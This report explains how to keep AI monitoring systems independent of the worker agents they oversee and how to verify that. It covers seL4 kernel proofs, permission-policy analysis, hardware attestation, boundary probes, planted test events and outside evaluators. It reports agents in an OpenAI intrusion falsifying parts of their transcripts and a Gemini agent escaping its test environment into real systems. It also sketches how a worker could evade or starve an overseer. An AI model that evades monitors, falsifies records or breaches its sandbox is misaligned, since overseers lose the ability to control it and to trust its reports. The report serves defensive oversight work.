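A less accurate overseer may be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with the worker's. Suppose the worker is wrong 5% of the time. One candidate overseer is also wrong 5% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the worker's. Another is wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1. The worker and the overseer are both wrong in 2.6% of cases with the first candidate and 1.2% with the second, though the second would probably raise more false alarms. These correlations are invented, but a company can estimate the real ones by testing both candidates on a mix of the worker's past mistakes and correct decisions.

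Fixed rules can find mistakes that a language model might miss. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of a faulty database command that pairs every row of one table with every row of another. Two tables of 10,000 rows each would produce 100 million plausible rows. A model that reads a few of them might miss the error, but a rule that counts them would catch it. The paper bases this claim on the example and doesn't measure it.

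Rules work much less well when the mistake looks normal. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers changed 374 tool calls so that they were wrong but correctly formatted. A rule-based monitor raised an alarm on 3.2% of these runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks run unaltered, so it had not detected the changes. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found a similar limit. A simple completeness check caught all seven runs in which an agent silently stopped early, but the monitors caught only one of three in which the agent made something up. The numbers are tiny, but Dubey sensibly concludes that detecting a plausible wrong value requires something outside the run to compare it with. For example, a rule that checks a payment against the customer's original invoice is much stronger than one that checks whether the amount is a number.

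People can judge cases that no rule covers, but they can't read everything, so the company has to decide what to show them. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and the monitor flags 90% of the failed runs and 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it flags about 109, of which nine failed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, conclude from this kind of problem that a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review.

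However, if people check only the runs that the overseer ranks as most suspicious, they are likely to miss mistakes that the worker and the overseer share, because those will be near the bottom of the list. People also need to check a random sample of the actions that the overseer approved. If they check 300 and find nothing harmful, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one approved action in 100 is harmful. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000. Sampling can therefore reveal frequent shared mistakes with a manageable number of checks, but it is unlikely to catch a rare, disastrous one.

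The reviewers also need the gateway's records. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a human reviewer may receive only a short summary written by the agent that acted, and so may miss the same things an AI overseer would have missed.

For most companies, rules that compare the worker's actions with outside data probably offer the most independence for the money, followed by random checks of approved actions. Using a monitor from a different model family also helps, but it is a weak substitute for either.

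### Who pays for the monitor?

An overseer can also lose its independence through the people in charge of it. Suppose the manager of a product pays for both the worker and the overseer, and the overseer pauses the worker three times a week, twice by mistake. The manager sees the delay from every false alarm but not the accidents that the pauses prevented. Each time the manager raises the threshold for an alarm, the change will seem like an improvement, and after a year the overseer may hardly ever object. The worker has changed nothing, so even the strong isolation guarantee holds.

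The three powers that matter most are paying for the overseer, setting its thresholds and switching it off. Anyone who has even one of them can make the overseer useless, so the team that depends on the worker should have none of them.

Monitoring at OpenAI's scale is expensive enough to tempt people to cut back on it. A central budget that grows with the number of workers can pay for it. Otherwise, a team that doubles its workers may leave the overseer with the same budget and half as much time for each record.

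A security team can set the thresholds, but the product manager should be able to challenge them, since a security team that isn't affected by delays may set them much too low. Both sides can use the results of the random checks of approved actions as evidence. Before raising a threshold, the security team can apply the new one to past cases and count how many real problems it would have missed.

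Switching off the monitor should require approval from somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the monitored agent's output, and that approval should expire after a few hours. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that developers explain what happens when a check fails and who can override it. Few do, and only seven of their 63 documents clearly described how a problem passes from the agent to somebody else.

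Hiring an outside firm to run the overseer separates it from a developer such as OpenAI, which builds both its agents and the system that monitors them. But if the product manager chooses the firm and can cancel its contract, the firm has a reason to raise fewer alarms. It would be more independent if the company's board hired it for a fixed term and received its reports directly. A company of five people has no separate security team and perhaps no real board, but it can still send notice of every threshold change and suspension to an outsider who would be harmed if the oversight failed, such as its largest customer.

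## What can be proved or attested about the separation?

A customer who hears about every change to the overseer's thresholds still has to take the company's word that the overseer is isolated. The company can show its design, but a design only describes what somebody meant to build. Before relying on the overseer, the customer can ask for stronger evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Separations it supports |
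|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof about the software that keeps programs apart | No program can change another's memory, or send it information, without permission | Process; also data, communication and one-way flow within a single machine |
| An automatic analysis of the cloud's permission settings | The settings allow no request of a given kind | Credential and data |
| Attestation, a signed report from a machine's hardware | The machine has loaded particular software | Process and credential, if there is other evidence that the software is sound |

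### A kernel that imitates separate machines

The simplest way to keep two programs apart is to put them on separate machines and connect them with only the wires they need. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed designing every secure system as if it worked this way, then using a small kernel, which he called a separation kernel, to imitate the separate machines on one processor. Each program gets its own partition and should observe the same things it would observe on a private machine.

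Earlier security kernels applied one secrecy policy to everything, and useful programs often had to break it. The ACCAT Guard, for example, passed messages between a highly secret system and a less secret one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to approve each one that came down. Its builders chose a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so every downward message had to go through special programs permitted to bypass the kernel. Verifying those programs took far more effort than planned. On such a kernel, an overseer would need the same kind of exemption to pause the systems it monitors. A separation kernel provides the partitions and the permitted channels but has no secrecy policy, so the programs at either end determine what is sent.

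One still has to prove that no other channels exist. Rushby's method is to cut the permitted channels and show that nothing remains. Suppose the worker's records reach the overseer through a shared buffer:

1. Replace the buffer with two separate ones, so that the worker writes to one and the overseer reads the other.
2. Prove that the worker and the overseer are now completely isolated from each other.
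3. Conclude that the original buffer was the only channel between them.

The main condition in the second step is that whenever the kernel carries out an operation for the worker:

> overseer's view of the machine afterwards = overseer's view beforehand

Another condition requires the worker's own view to change exactly as it would on a private machine. Four more deal mainly with devices, which can change memory or interrupt the processor on their own.

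Rushby's example was the Secure User Environment, a kernel from a British military research establishment that took up only about 5,000 words of memory. It stayed small because each program had a fixed block of memory, devices could not write to memory directly, and each program ran until it chose to give up the processor. Rushby thought the last of these acceptable because the whole machine served one purpose. It would be a bad choice for an overseer, because a worker that never gave up the processor would stop the overseer from running without changing anything in the overseer's partition.

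### What the seL4 proofs establish

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It handles only basics such as memory, running programs and the messages between them, and it controls access with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Hardy preferred.

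The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, a more detailed version that specifies how, and the C code that carries it out. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version never departs from the abstract one. A program called Isabelle checked every step. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and malformed requests can't subvert it.

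As Klein and colleagues acknowledged, the code could have the same bugs as the specification. But the specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice mistakes in it.

The proof took about 20 person-years, about nine of which went into general tools and research. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. The proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor. Many of the defects had simple causes, such as typing errors, but could still have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

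Even a correct kernel will let the worker rewrite the overseer's memory if the worker holds a capability for it. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* later proved that no program can write anything without the authority to write it, and set an upper limit on how a program's authority can change. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how these results combine. If the worker can't change the overseer's memory in one step, and can't gain the authority to do so, then it can't change that memory in any number of steps, whatever code it runs.

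This is close to the strong isolation guarantee, at least for one machine. It holds only if the initial settings give the worker no control over another partition and if no partition can pass capabilities to another. The company has to remove the arrows from the authority graph first, and the proof then shows that the worker can't add any. These results took only 7.4 person-months because the researchers could work with the abstract specification and rely on the earlier proof to extend the results to the code.

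In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a proof about information flow in a second paper with the short title *seL4*. The proof uses a variant of noninterference and covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C at the time. Suppose the company's settings allow no information to pass from the overseer to the worker. Take two machine states that look identical to the worker but contain different findings written by the overseer. After the kernel's next step, the two states must still look identical to the worker. The settings can allow records to flow from the worker to the overseer, so the proof covers one-way flow between partitions.

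The researchers had to change the kernel to make this true. The old scheduler's choice of what to run next could depend on activity in other partitions, so a program could have learned something about that activity from the schedule. The new scheduler gives each partition a turn in a fixed order. The project took about 41 person-months, about half of which went into changing the kernel, its specifications and the earlier proofs.

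### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The proofs depend on several assumptions, and some of them would be awkward for an overseer:

- The researchers' models of the kernel don't include time, so the information-flow proof gives very little assurance about timing channels. The models also leave out most of the detail of processor caches, through which one program's activity can affect another's speed.
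- Devices must not read or write memory directly. The graphics processors that run language models normally do exactly that, so an overseer's model would fall outside the proofs.
- For the information-flow result, the company must turn off every interrupt except the timer's. A disk or network card then can't signal that it has finished, and its software has to keep checking.
- The hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel must work correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.
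- Somebody must set up the partitions correctly. The researchers proved that the design of a program for doing this was sound, but by 2014 they hadn't proved that its code followed the design.

The 2009 proof also assumed a correct compiler, but later work checked the compiled program directly. The proofs now cover more types of processor, including Intel's, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

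The proofs' gap around timing matters more for some separations than for others. A worker might learn something from how long an operation takes, but it can't rewrite the overseer's prompt that way. Klein and colleagues call the integrity theorem extremely strong, but say the information-flow theorem is "not an iron-clad statement of security". The proofs therefore support process separation very well, and communication separation and one-way flow less well. They don't support credential separation in a cloud at all, because the kernel can't control which credentials other machines accept.

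Few companies run their agents on seL4. Most use Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, and a similar proof for all of it isn't feasible for now. A company could instead run the small gate that holds the worker's tool calls on a verified kernel and leave the overseer's model on ordinary machines. The gate wouldn't need to change often, which helps because each change to verified software means repairing its proof. When Klein and colleagues added a simple new request to seL4, the repair took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year because the change broke rules the rest of the proof relied on.

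Even a perfect kernel would not be enough to prove the separation. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011, saying that meeting them didn't give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel.

### Does any forbidden request get through?

In a cloud, the provider's permission system decides whether a worker's request succeeds. It applies policies the company has written, often over several years and without anyone reading them all together. In 2018, Amazon introduced Zelkova, a tool that turns its cloud's access policies into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to answer questions about them.

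A request has an identity, an action, a resource and some circumstances, such as the network address it comes from. A policy contains statements that allow or deny any request matching a pattern. In simplified form, the rule for combining them is:

> allowed = (at least one "allow" statement matches) and (no "deny" statement matches)

Suppose the company wants to know whether any worker can write to the overseer's log store, and finds three relevant statements:

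1. Allow the gateway to add records to "oversight-logs".
2. Allow any identity in the engineering department to write to any store whose name ends in "-logs".
3. Deny workers access to "oversight-logs" from outside the company's network.

An engineer wrote the second statement years ago, for the logs of a build system. The workers belong to the engineering department, but anyone skimming the third statement might think it keeps them out. The company's question becomes this formula:

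> (identity is a worker) and (action is a write) and (store is "oversight-logs") and (1 or 2 matches) and (3 doesn't match)

The solver searches for values that make the formula true, and here it finds some. Worker 17 can write to the store from inside the company's network, because the second statement allows the request and the third doesn't apply. If the company deletes "from outside the company's network" from the third statement, no values can make the formula true, so the answer is no.

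The solver works with the patterns rather than individual requests, so its answer covers every possible request. Trying each one would take too long, because 200 workers, ten kinds of write and about 4.3 billion possible network addresses make 8.6 trillion combinations, before counting file names.

The company has to choose the ten kinds of write carefully. They should include deleting and overwriting records, shortening how long the store keeps them, and changing the store's own policy. If the question covers only adding records, the answer could be no even if the worker can delete every record.

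The same method can compare a new policy with a fixed limit, by checking whether the policy allows any request that the limit forbids. The company could set a limit under which only the gateway may write to the log store, and reject any new policy that exceeds it. Amazon has since built such checks into its IAM Access Analyzer. It has also designed a newer policy language, Cedar, to be easier to analyse.

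### What a "no" leaves open

A "no" means that the permission system would refuse every such request, given the policies that the company supplied and assuming that the formulas match the way the real system works. If the solver runs out of time, it hasn't answered no, and the company should treat the result as a yes. Several authority paths also lie outside the formula:

- The worker may need two steps, such as starting a server under the gateway's identity and then writing from it. Each query covers a single request, so the company has to ask separately about every possible arrow in the authority graph. The six identities in the earlier example have 30 possible arrows, and each arrow can stand for several kinds of power.
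- The deployment pipeline may be a confused deputy. The policies determine what it may do, but not on whose behalf.
- The worker may have found the gateway's key in a file. The permission system would then treat its requests as the gateway's.
- Some permissions belong to other systems, such as the code repository, the identity provider and the accounts of the cloud provider's own staff.
- A service may fail to apply its policies, as happened with the missing authorisation check in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent.

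Policy analysis therefore gives evidence of credential and data separation but doesn't prove either. Amazon's similar tool for network routes gives some evidence of communication separation. Despite the gaps, a company should probably start with this kind of analysis because it takes minutes or hours instead of person-years, works on systems that companies already use, and finds carelessly written wildcards that a reviewer might miss.

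### How attestation works

Attestation is meant to let a customer check whether the machine in the data centre runs the software that a proof or policy analysis describes. The proof and the analysis can't establish this, even if they contain no errors. Attestation usually relies on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud provider's software can't read it.

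RFC 9334, a description of remote attestation that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, gives names to the parties:

| Role | In the example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the overseer |
| Verifier | A service that the customer trusts to check the report |
| Relying party | The key service, which holds the key for reading the worker's records |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the chip's signing key |
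| Reference value provider | The team that built the overseer's software and published its expected hashes |

The overseer gets its key as follows:

1. The verifier sends the overseer's machine a nonce, a random number for a single use, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
2. The processor hashes the software that the machine starts with, and that software hashes whatever it loads afterwards. Engineers call this measuring.
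3. The processor signs a report that contains the first hash, the nonce and the hash of a public key that the overseer has just created.
4. The machine sends the verifier the report, the public key and the later hashes. The verifier can trust the later hashes if the first one shows that trustworthy software made them.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the hashes with the published ones, and tells the key service the result.
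6. The key service encrypts the key to the records with the overseer's public key and sends it.

The report covers the public key, so only the machine that produced the report can use the key that the key service sends. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a genuine report from the overseer's machine and ask the service to send the key somewhere else. This solves the earlier problem of a copy of the overseer that presents a valid token.

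Attestation uses hashes to identify the software that a machine has loaded. Those hashes stay the same if an attacker later takes over the overseer through a bug. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and needs some reason to trust the attested software.

### Omega

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega that applies attestation to AI agents. It aims to protect them even if an attacker controls the cloud provider's software. Omega's design puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and uses a feature of AMD's processors to divide it into three layers:

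| Layer | What runs there |
|---|---|
| Most privileged | A small monitor that controls the other layers and stores their measurements |
| Middle | Software that starts agents, checks their tool calls against written policies and keeps a tamper-evident log |
| Least privileged | The agents and the service that runs their language model |

The agents have no network access of their own, so every tool call must go through the middle layer. The model runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor that protects its own memory and produces its own attestation report. Omega ties that report to the main one by including its hash there.

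Attesting everything for every request would take about 25 seconds: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can instead reuse these results and measure only what has changed for each new request. Measuring a user's input and the agent's output takes about 0.2 seconds.

In tests by Bodea and colleagues on a set of web tasks, each turn took an average of 7% longer with Omega than with agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with agents in containers. But Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a setup that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine. These figures exclude measurement time. Checking a tool call against the policies took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model response.

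The prototype, however, didn't include the division into layers, and the researchers ran the tests without the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between layers would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which seems plausible, but they haven't shown that the finished barrier works. They did check the attestation protocol with an automatic prover. It confirmed that when a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine copy of Omega, provided the chip makers' own attestation is sound.

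An overseer would be best protected in Omega's middle layer, but adding a language model there would make the trusted software far larger. A company would probably put only the gate in that layer and run the overseer as another agent. If the worker and the overseer used the same model, they would share one service, so the worker could starve the overseer of model calls, a form of denial of service that Omega doesn't claim to prevent.

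### When somebody can open the server

Omega also excludes physical attacks. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protection in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing chips, and one team extracted keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

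That position is reasonable for a worker agent, which can't attach equipment to a server. The attacks matter much more when the threat comes from people, because a technician at the data centre could carry one out, and so could the company itself if it wanted to deceive its customer. A stolen signing key also works from anywhere until the chip maker revokes it, so a false report could come from a machine with no protection.

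The customer should therefore ask who can open the server. The customer would be safer accepting reports only from a list of known chips, housed in a data centre that neither the company nor its staff can enter. The customer would then have to trust the data centre's operator, though attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### What a model's hash shows

A company can include a hash of the overseer's model weights in the attestation report, which is useful if somebody has tested the model. If an auditor gives the model 1,000 of the worker's past mistakes and it catches 900, attestation can then show that the same model is watching the worker today.

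A model that approves every action still has a valid hash, and attestation would confirm that the company is using that model. Only testing provides evidence about the model's judgement.

The test result also applies only if everything else that affects the verdict is the same, so the report should cover the prompt, the thresholds and the software that chooses which records the model reads. One extra sentence in the prompt could make the model ignore database exports without changing the hash of its weights. The overseer's memory is harder to cover because it changes every day, so nobody can publish an expected hash for it. The company could attest the program that writes the memory, and have the auditor repeat the test from time to time with a recent copy.

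If a provider hosts the model, the company usually can't hash the weights itself. The provider would have to run the model on attested hardware and publish the hash. Otherwise the company has to trust the provider's claim about which model gave the verdict.

Matching hashes of the model weights would show that the worker and the overseer run on the same model. Different hashes prove very little, since a small amount of extra training changes the hash but may leave the two models with the same blind spots.

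### A guarantee that assumes isolation

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a guarantee that an agent can't break the terms of its contract, even if the agent is malicious. The agent must submit every tool call with a mathematical proof that the call respects the terms. A program called the Airlock works out what needs proving, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the trusted program can stay small.

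In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If it has already committed €900, a €1,200 booking would bring the total to €2,100. No valid proof could show that this stays within the budget, so the Airlock would refuse the call. It would also refuse a call to send the passport to an address in a hostile email, without having to recognise that the email is hostile.

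The guarantee covers every possible agent because the Airlock lets the agent reach the outside world only through the tools in the contract. If the agent had a copy of the passport and could also reach an ordinary mail server, it could send the passport anywhere without proving anything. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to that agent. A company can't offer the theorem as evidence that its worker is isolated, because the theorem assumes the isolation.

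The parties also have to trust the descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool's description omits a fee, the agent can give a correct proof that it will stay within the budget and then exceed it.

Some contract terms need judgement, such as whether a hotel is good enough. The parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and accept that model's rating as the truth for the purposes of the contract. The agent can't keep asking until it gets a better rating, because the Airlock records the first one. But if the model gives a bad hotel a passing rating, the agent can still prove that booking it respects the contract.

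The parties use attestation to check the Airlock itself. Ciliberto and colleagues conclude that anyone may host one, since the parties check what software is running and not who runs it. The physical attacks make this doubtful. A travel agency that hosted the Airlock on its own server would have the access those attacks require, and might be able to produce a valid report for an altered Airlock. A host that both sides trust would be safer, and Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest this.

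## How can the separation be tested while the system runs?

A proof or policy analysis can be correct when it is done and become outdated as the system changes. The company may give the worker agent an extra permission for one task and forget to remove it. A team may add a shared file store that isn't in the authority graph. An engineer may open a connection to the overseer's machine for an urgent repair and leave it open for months.

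The settings can also be wrong from the start. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes such a case in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. Because of a mistake in the settings, a Gemini agent taking a cybersecurity test could reach the internet from an environment that was meant to contain it. It got into three real systems before stopping. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test began would probably have revealed the error.

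### Trying the boundary as the worker

To check that the worker can't change the overseer's settings, the company can write a small program, called a probe, that tries to save a harmless file among those settings. The probe has to run on the worker's machine, under the worker's account and with the worker's keys, because an administrator making the same attempt from a laptop would test the administrator's permissions instead of the worker's.

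The probe should try to reach each forbidden result through every tool the worker has, because Li and colleagues found that a write refused by one tool could succeed through another. It should also try actions the worker is allowed to take, such as saving a file in its own workspace or sending a permitted request to another machine. If the worker's machine had lost its network connection, every forbidden request to another machine would fail and the boundary would appear to work. The permitted request would fail too, which would show the company that the test was invalid.

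Assaraf counts a test as passed only if the attempt has no outside effect and the block leaves a complete record. He sells monitoring, so he has a reason to care about records, but the rule is good. If the gateway blocked a real worker's write without recording it, the overseer would never learn of the attempt.

### RecreationWorld's check before every run

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) describes an evaluation platform from Alibaba that tests its isolation boundary before each run. An agent gets a running application and up to 20 hours to build a copy of it, on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android or the web. Hidden tests then score the copy. The agent could cheat by reading the tests or finding the original's source code, so the platform has to block access to both.

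The probe runs under the same identity or access token the agent will use. It checks that the agent can't read the protected folders and can write to its workspace. If the check fails, the platform records an infrastructure failure and gives the model no score. That seems right, since a zero would penalize the model for the platform's fault, and an ordinary score might reward it for cheating.

On Windows, the platform blocks outgoing connections and adds temporary exceptions for the few that the agent needs. After the run, it checks that the old firewall settings are back and that no temporary rule remains, and it discards the run if either check fails. The company could treat repairs the same way, by requiring whoever opens a connection to the overseer to schedule a probe that confirms the connection has been closed.

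The researchers admit several gaps:

- On Ubuntu, the network filter applies to the agent's user account. If the agent gained greater powers on the machine, the filter might no longer hold.
- On Android, the current release doesn't verify that a filter is blocking network traffic. The agent could also, in principle, recover the original application from the emulator, the software that imitates a phone.
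- On Windows, the platform tests whether a forbidden connection fails only when it has a reachable address to try. Otherwise it relies on the firewall's settings.

A probe also checks only for the leaks somebody thought of. In one Ubuntu run, the agent couldn't open the original's files, but information about the machine's running programs still revealed which software the original was built with. This didn't help the agent much, since its copy passed under 7% of the tests. The company should add a check for each such leak to its probe, or it will find the same one again after the next change.

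RecreationWorld's runs end within a day, so a check before each run may be enough. The company's workers may run for weeks, so the company has to repeat the check while they work.

### Breaking parts on purpose

A probe can't show what happens when the overseer fails, so an engineer has to make the overseer fail and compare the result with the design.

| Deliberate fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
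| Stop the overseer | The watchdog raises the alarm within about 30 seconds, and the gate stops releasing the worker's calls |
| Revoke the key that the overseer uses to read records | The program's heartbeat may continue, but a test record gets no verdict and the alarm sounds |
| Cut the link between the gateway and the overseer | The gateway stores and numbers the records, pauses the worker before its storage fills, and later delivers every record |
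| Remove the overseer's rules | The gate refuses every call that needs a verdict |

Testing one kind of fault doesn't show how the system handles others. A company that tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit only with a rule-evaluation error would conclude that it fails closed, and would miss that by default it allows everything when it has no rules.

The engineer should also measure how long each response takes. After the overseer stops, the worker should complete about 15 more commands before the gate's 30-second permission expires. If it completes 40, something other than the overseer is probably renewing the permission.

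It seems better to run these tests on the live system than on a copy, using one of the 200 workers at a time. A copy would be safer, but it won't contain the forgotten permissions and open connections that the company is looking for. The worker used in each test should have only a harmless task, because it will run unwatched if the gate fails open.

The company can run tests that deliberately break parts of the system only where it controls those parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation can no longer act alone in this way once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. If a supplier runs part of the observation path, the contract has to allow someone to disconnect that part for the test.

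### Planting events that the overseer should report

The overseer could survive all these faults and still miss events it should report. The company can test for this by planting an event. For example, it can create a file of invented customer records that no task requires, and have a worker request it through the gateway. The overseer should issue a finding and page the engineer.

The test should run until somebody pauses the worker or gives a reason for not pausing it. In June, OpenAI would have passed a test that ended with the alert, because the monitoring tool worked, but the staff let the agents continue.

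Planted events become useless if people or the overseer learn to recognise them. If the company plants one every Monday at nine, the overseer may write in its memory that odd requests on Monday mornings are harmless. Someone outside the team that runs the overseer should choose the events and their times, and keep the list where neither the team nor the overseer can read it. Afterwards, that person should mark the finding as planted so nobody mistakes it for a real incident.

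The events should also vary in difficulty. An overseer that notices a request for 50,000 customer records may not notice a small change to a login rule. The worker's past mistakes make good test events if the overseer hasn't seen them before.

### Comparing the records with somebody else's

An overseer can't report an action that never reached it. The company can find such actions through reconciliation, which means matching the gateway's records with those of an outside system.

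Suppose the gateway forwarded 10,000 of the worker's calls to the cloud provider yesterday, but the provider's log shows 10,003 under the worker's identity. If both logs cover the same period, three calls bypassed the gateway. Perhaps an old script uses the worker's key, or the worker has found another route. The company should match each call by its number rather than compare totals, because the totals would agree if the provider's log also lacked three calls that the gateway had recorded.

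If there are too many calls to match every one, the company should draw a random sample from the provider's log and look for each sampled call in the gateway's log. A sample from the gateway's log can't contain calls that the gateway missed.

Wijk and colleagues did something similar at OpenAI, using a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which is a good reason to check transcripts against records that the agents can't write.

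### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the company makes 300 attempts to get past a control and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The company can find the highest p that would still give this result 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

It can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one attempt in 100 would succeed, the same limit as for 300 clean checks of approved actions. For other numbers of clean trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 clean trials would lower it to about 0.1%.

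If the overseer reports 18 of 20 planted events, or 90%, its true rate for such events could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. In a boundary test, however, if the worker changes the overseer's prompt even once, the guarantee that it *cannot* do so is false.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the worker will do. A permission system normally gives the same answer to the same request, so repeating one request 300 times reveals little more than making it once. The company needs 300 different attempts, chosen at random from the kinds of action it worries about.

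Random testing works reasonably well for accidents, since a worker that makes a mistake isn't choosing it to get past the boundary. It works less well against a worker that searches for a gap. Suppose there are 10,000 routes to the overseer's settings and one is open. A random test of 300 routes would miss it 97% of the time, and the company would correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the routes are open. But a worker that tried a new route every two seconds would find the open one within about five and a half hours, and 200 workers dividing the routes between them would find it in less than two minutes.

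A worker can also get through by trying repeatedly, even if every attempt has the same small chance of success. At 1% per attempt, a worker that tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If the overseer pauses the worker after five refusals, that chance falls to about 5%. But 200 workers with five attempts each could make 1,000 attempts, so the overseer has to count refusals across all workers as well as for each one.

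If the worker is searching for gaps in the boundary, the company should rely more on policy analysis, which covers every request of a given kind instead of a sample. It can also pay skilled testers to look for gaps using the worker's permissions. As Anderson observed, the boundary wouldn't be proven secure if they found none, but a record of who searched, for how many days and with what access is much more informative than "passed".

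### Six days at OpenAI

When the people who built the separation test it, they are likely to overlook the same gaps they missed while building it, and the team that depends on the worker has a reason to choose easy tests. Somebody else should choose at least some of the tests. That could be another team in the company, but a customer will probably want someone from outside.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what access outsiders can get after a serious incident. Two of the three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI first offered them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days in late July and August 2026.

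The investigators had to answer seven agreed questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. So they couldn't test the separation, although they learned a lot about how it had failed.

The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. For the first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation.

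OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state whether the redactions mattered. They described a few redactions that were important to their conclusions and reported no others. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators' independence had limits. The AI agents that helped them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators admitted that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them. They also worried, as any outsider who needs an invitation will, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

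### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised that evaluators there would have "employee-like access".

In October, Anthropic began giving six people from the outside evaluator METR roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, along with company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment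 and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, since Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract if it displeased Anthropic.

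In a separate project, begun before the pledge, METR assessed how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results in November. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

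OpenAI announced four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have these assignments:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

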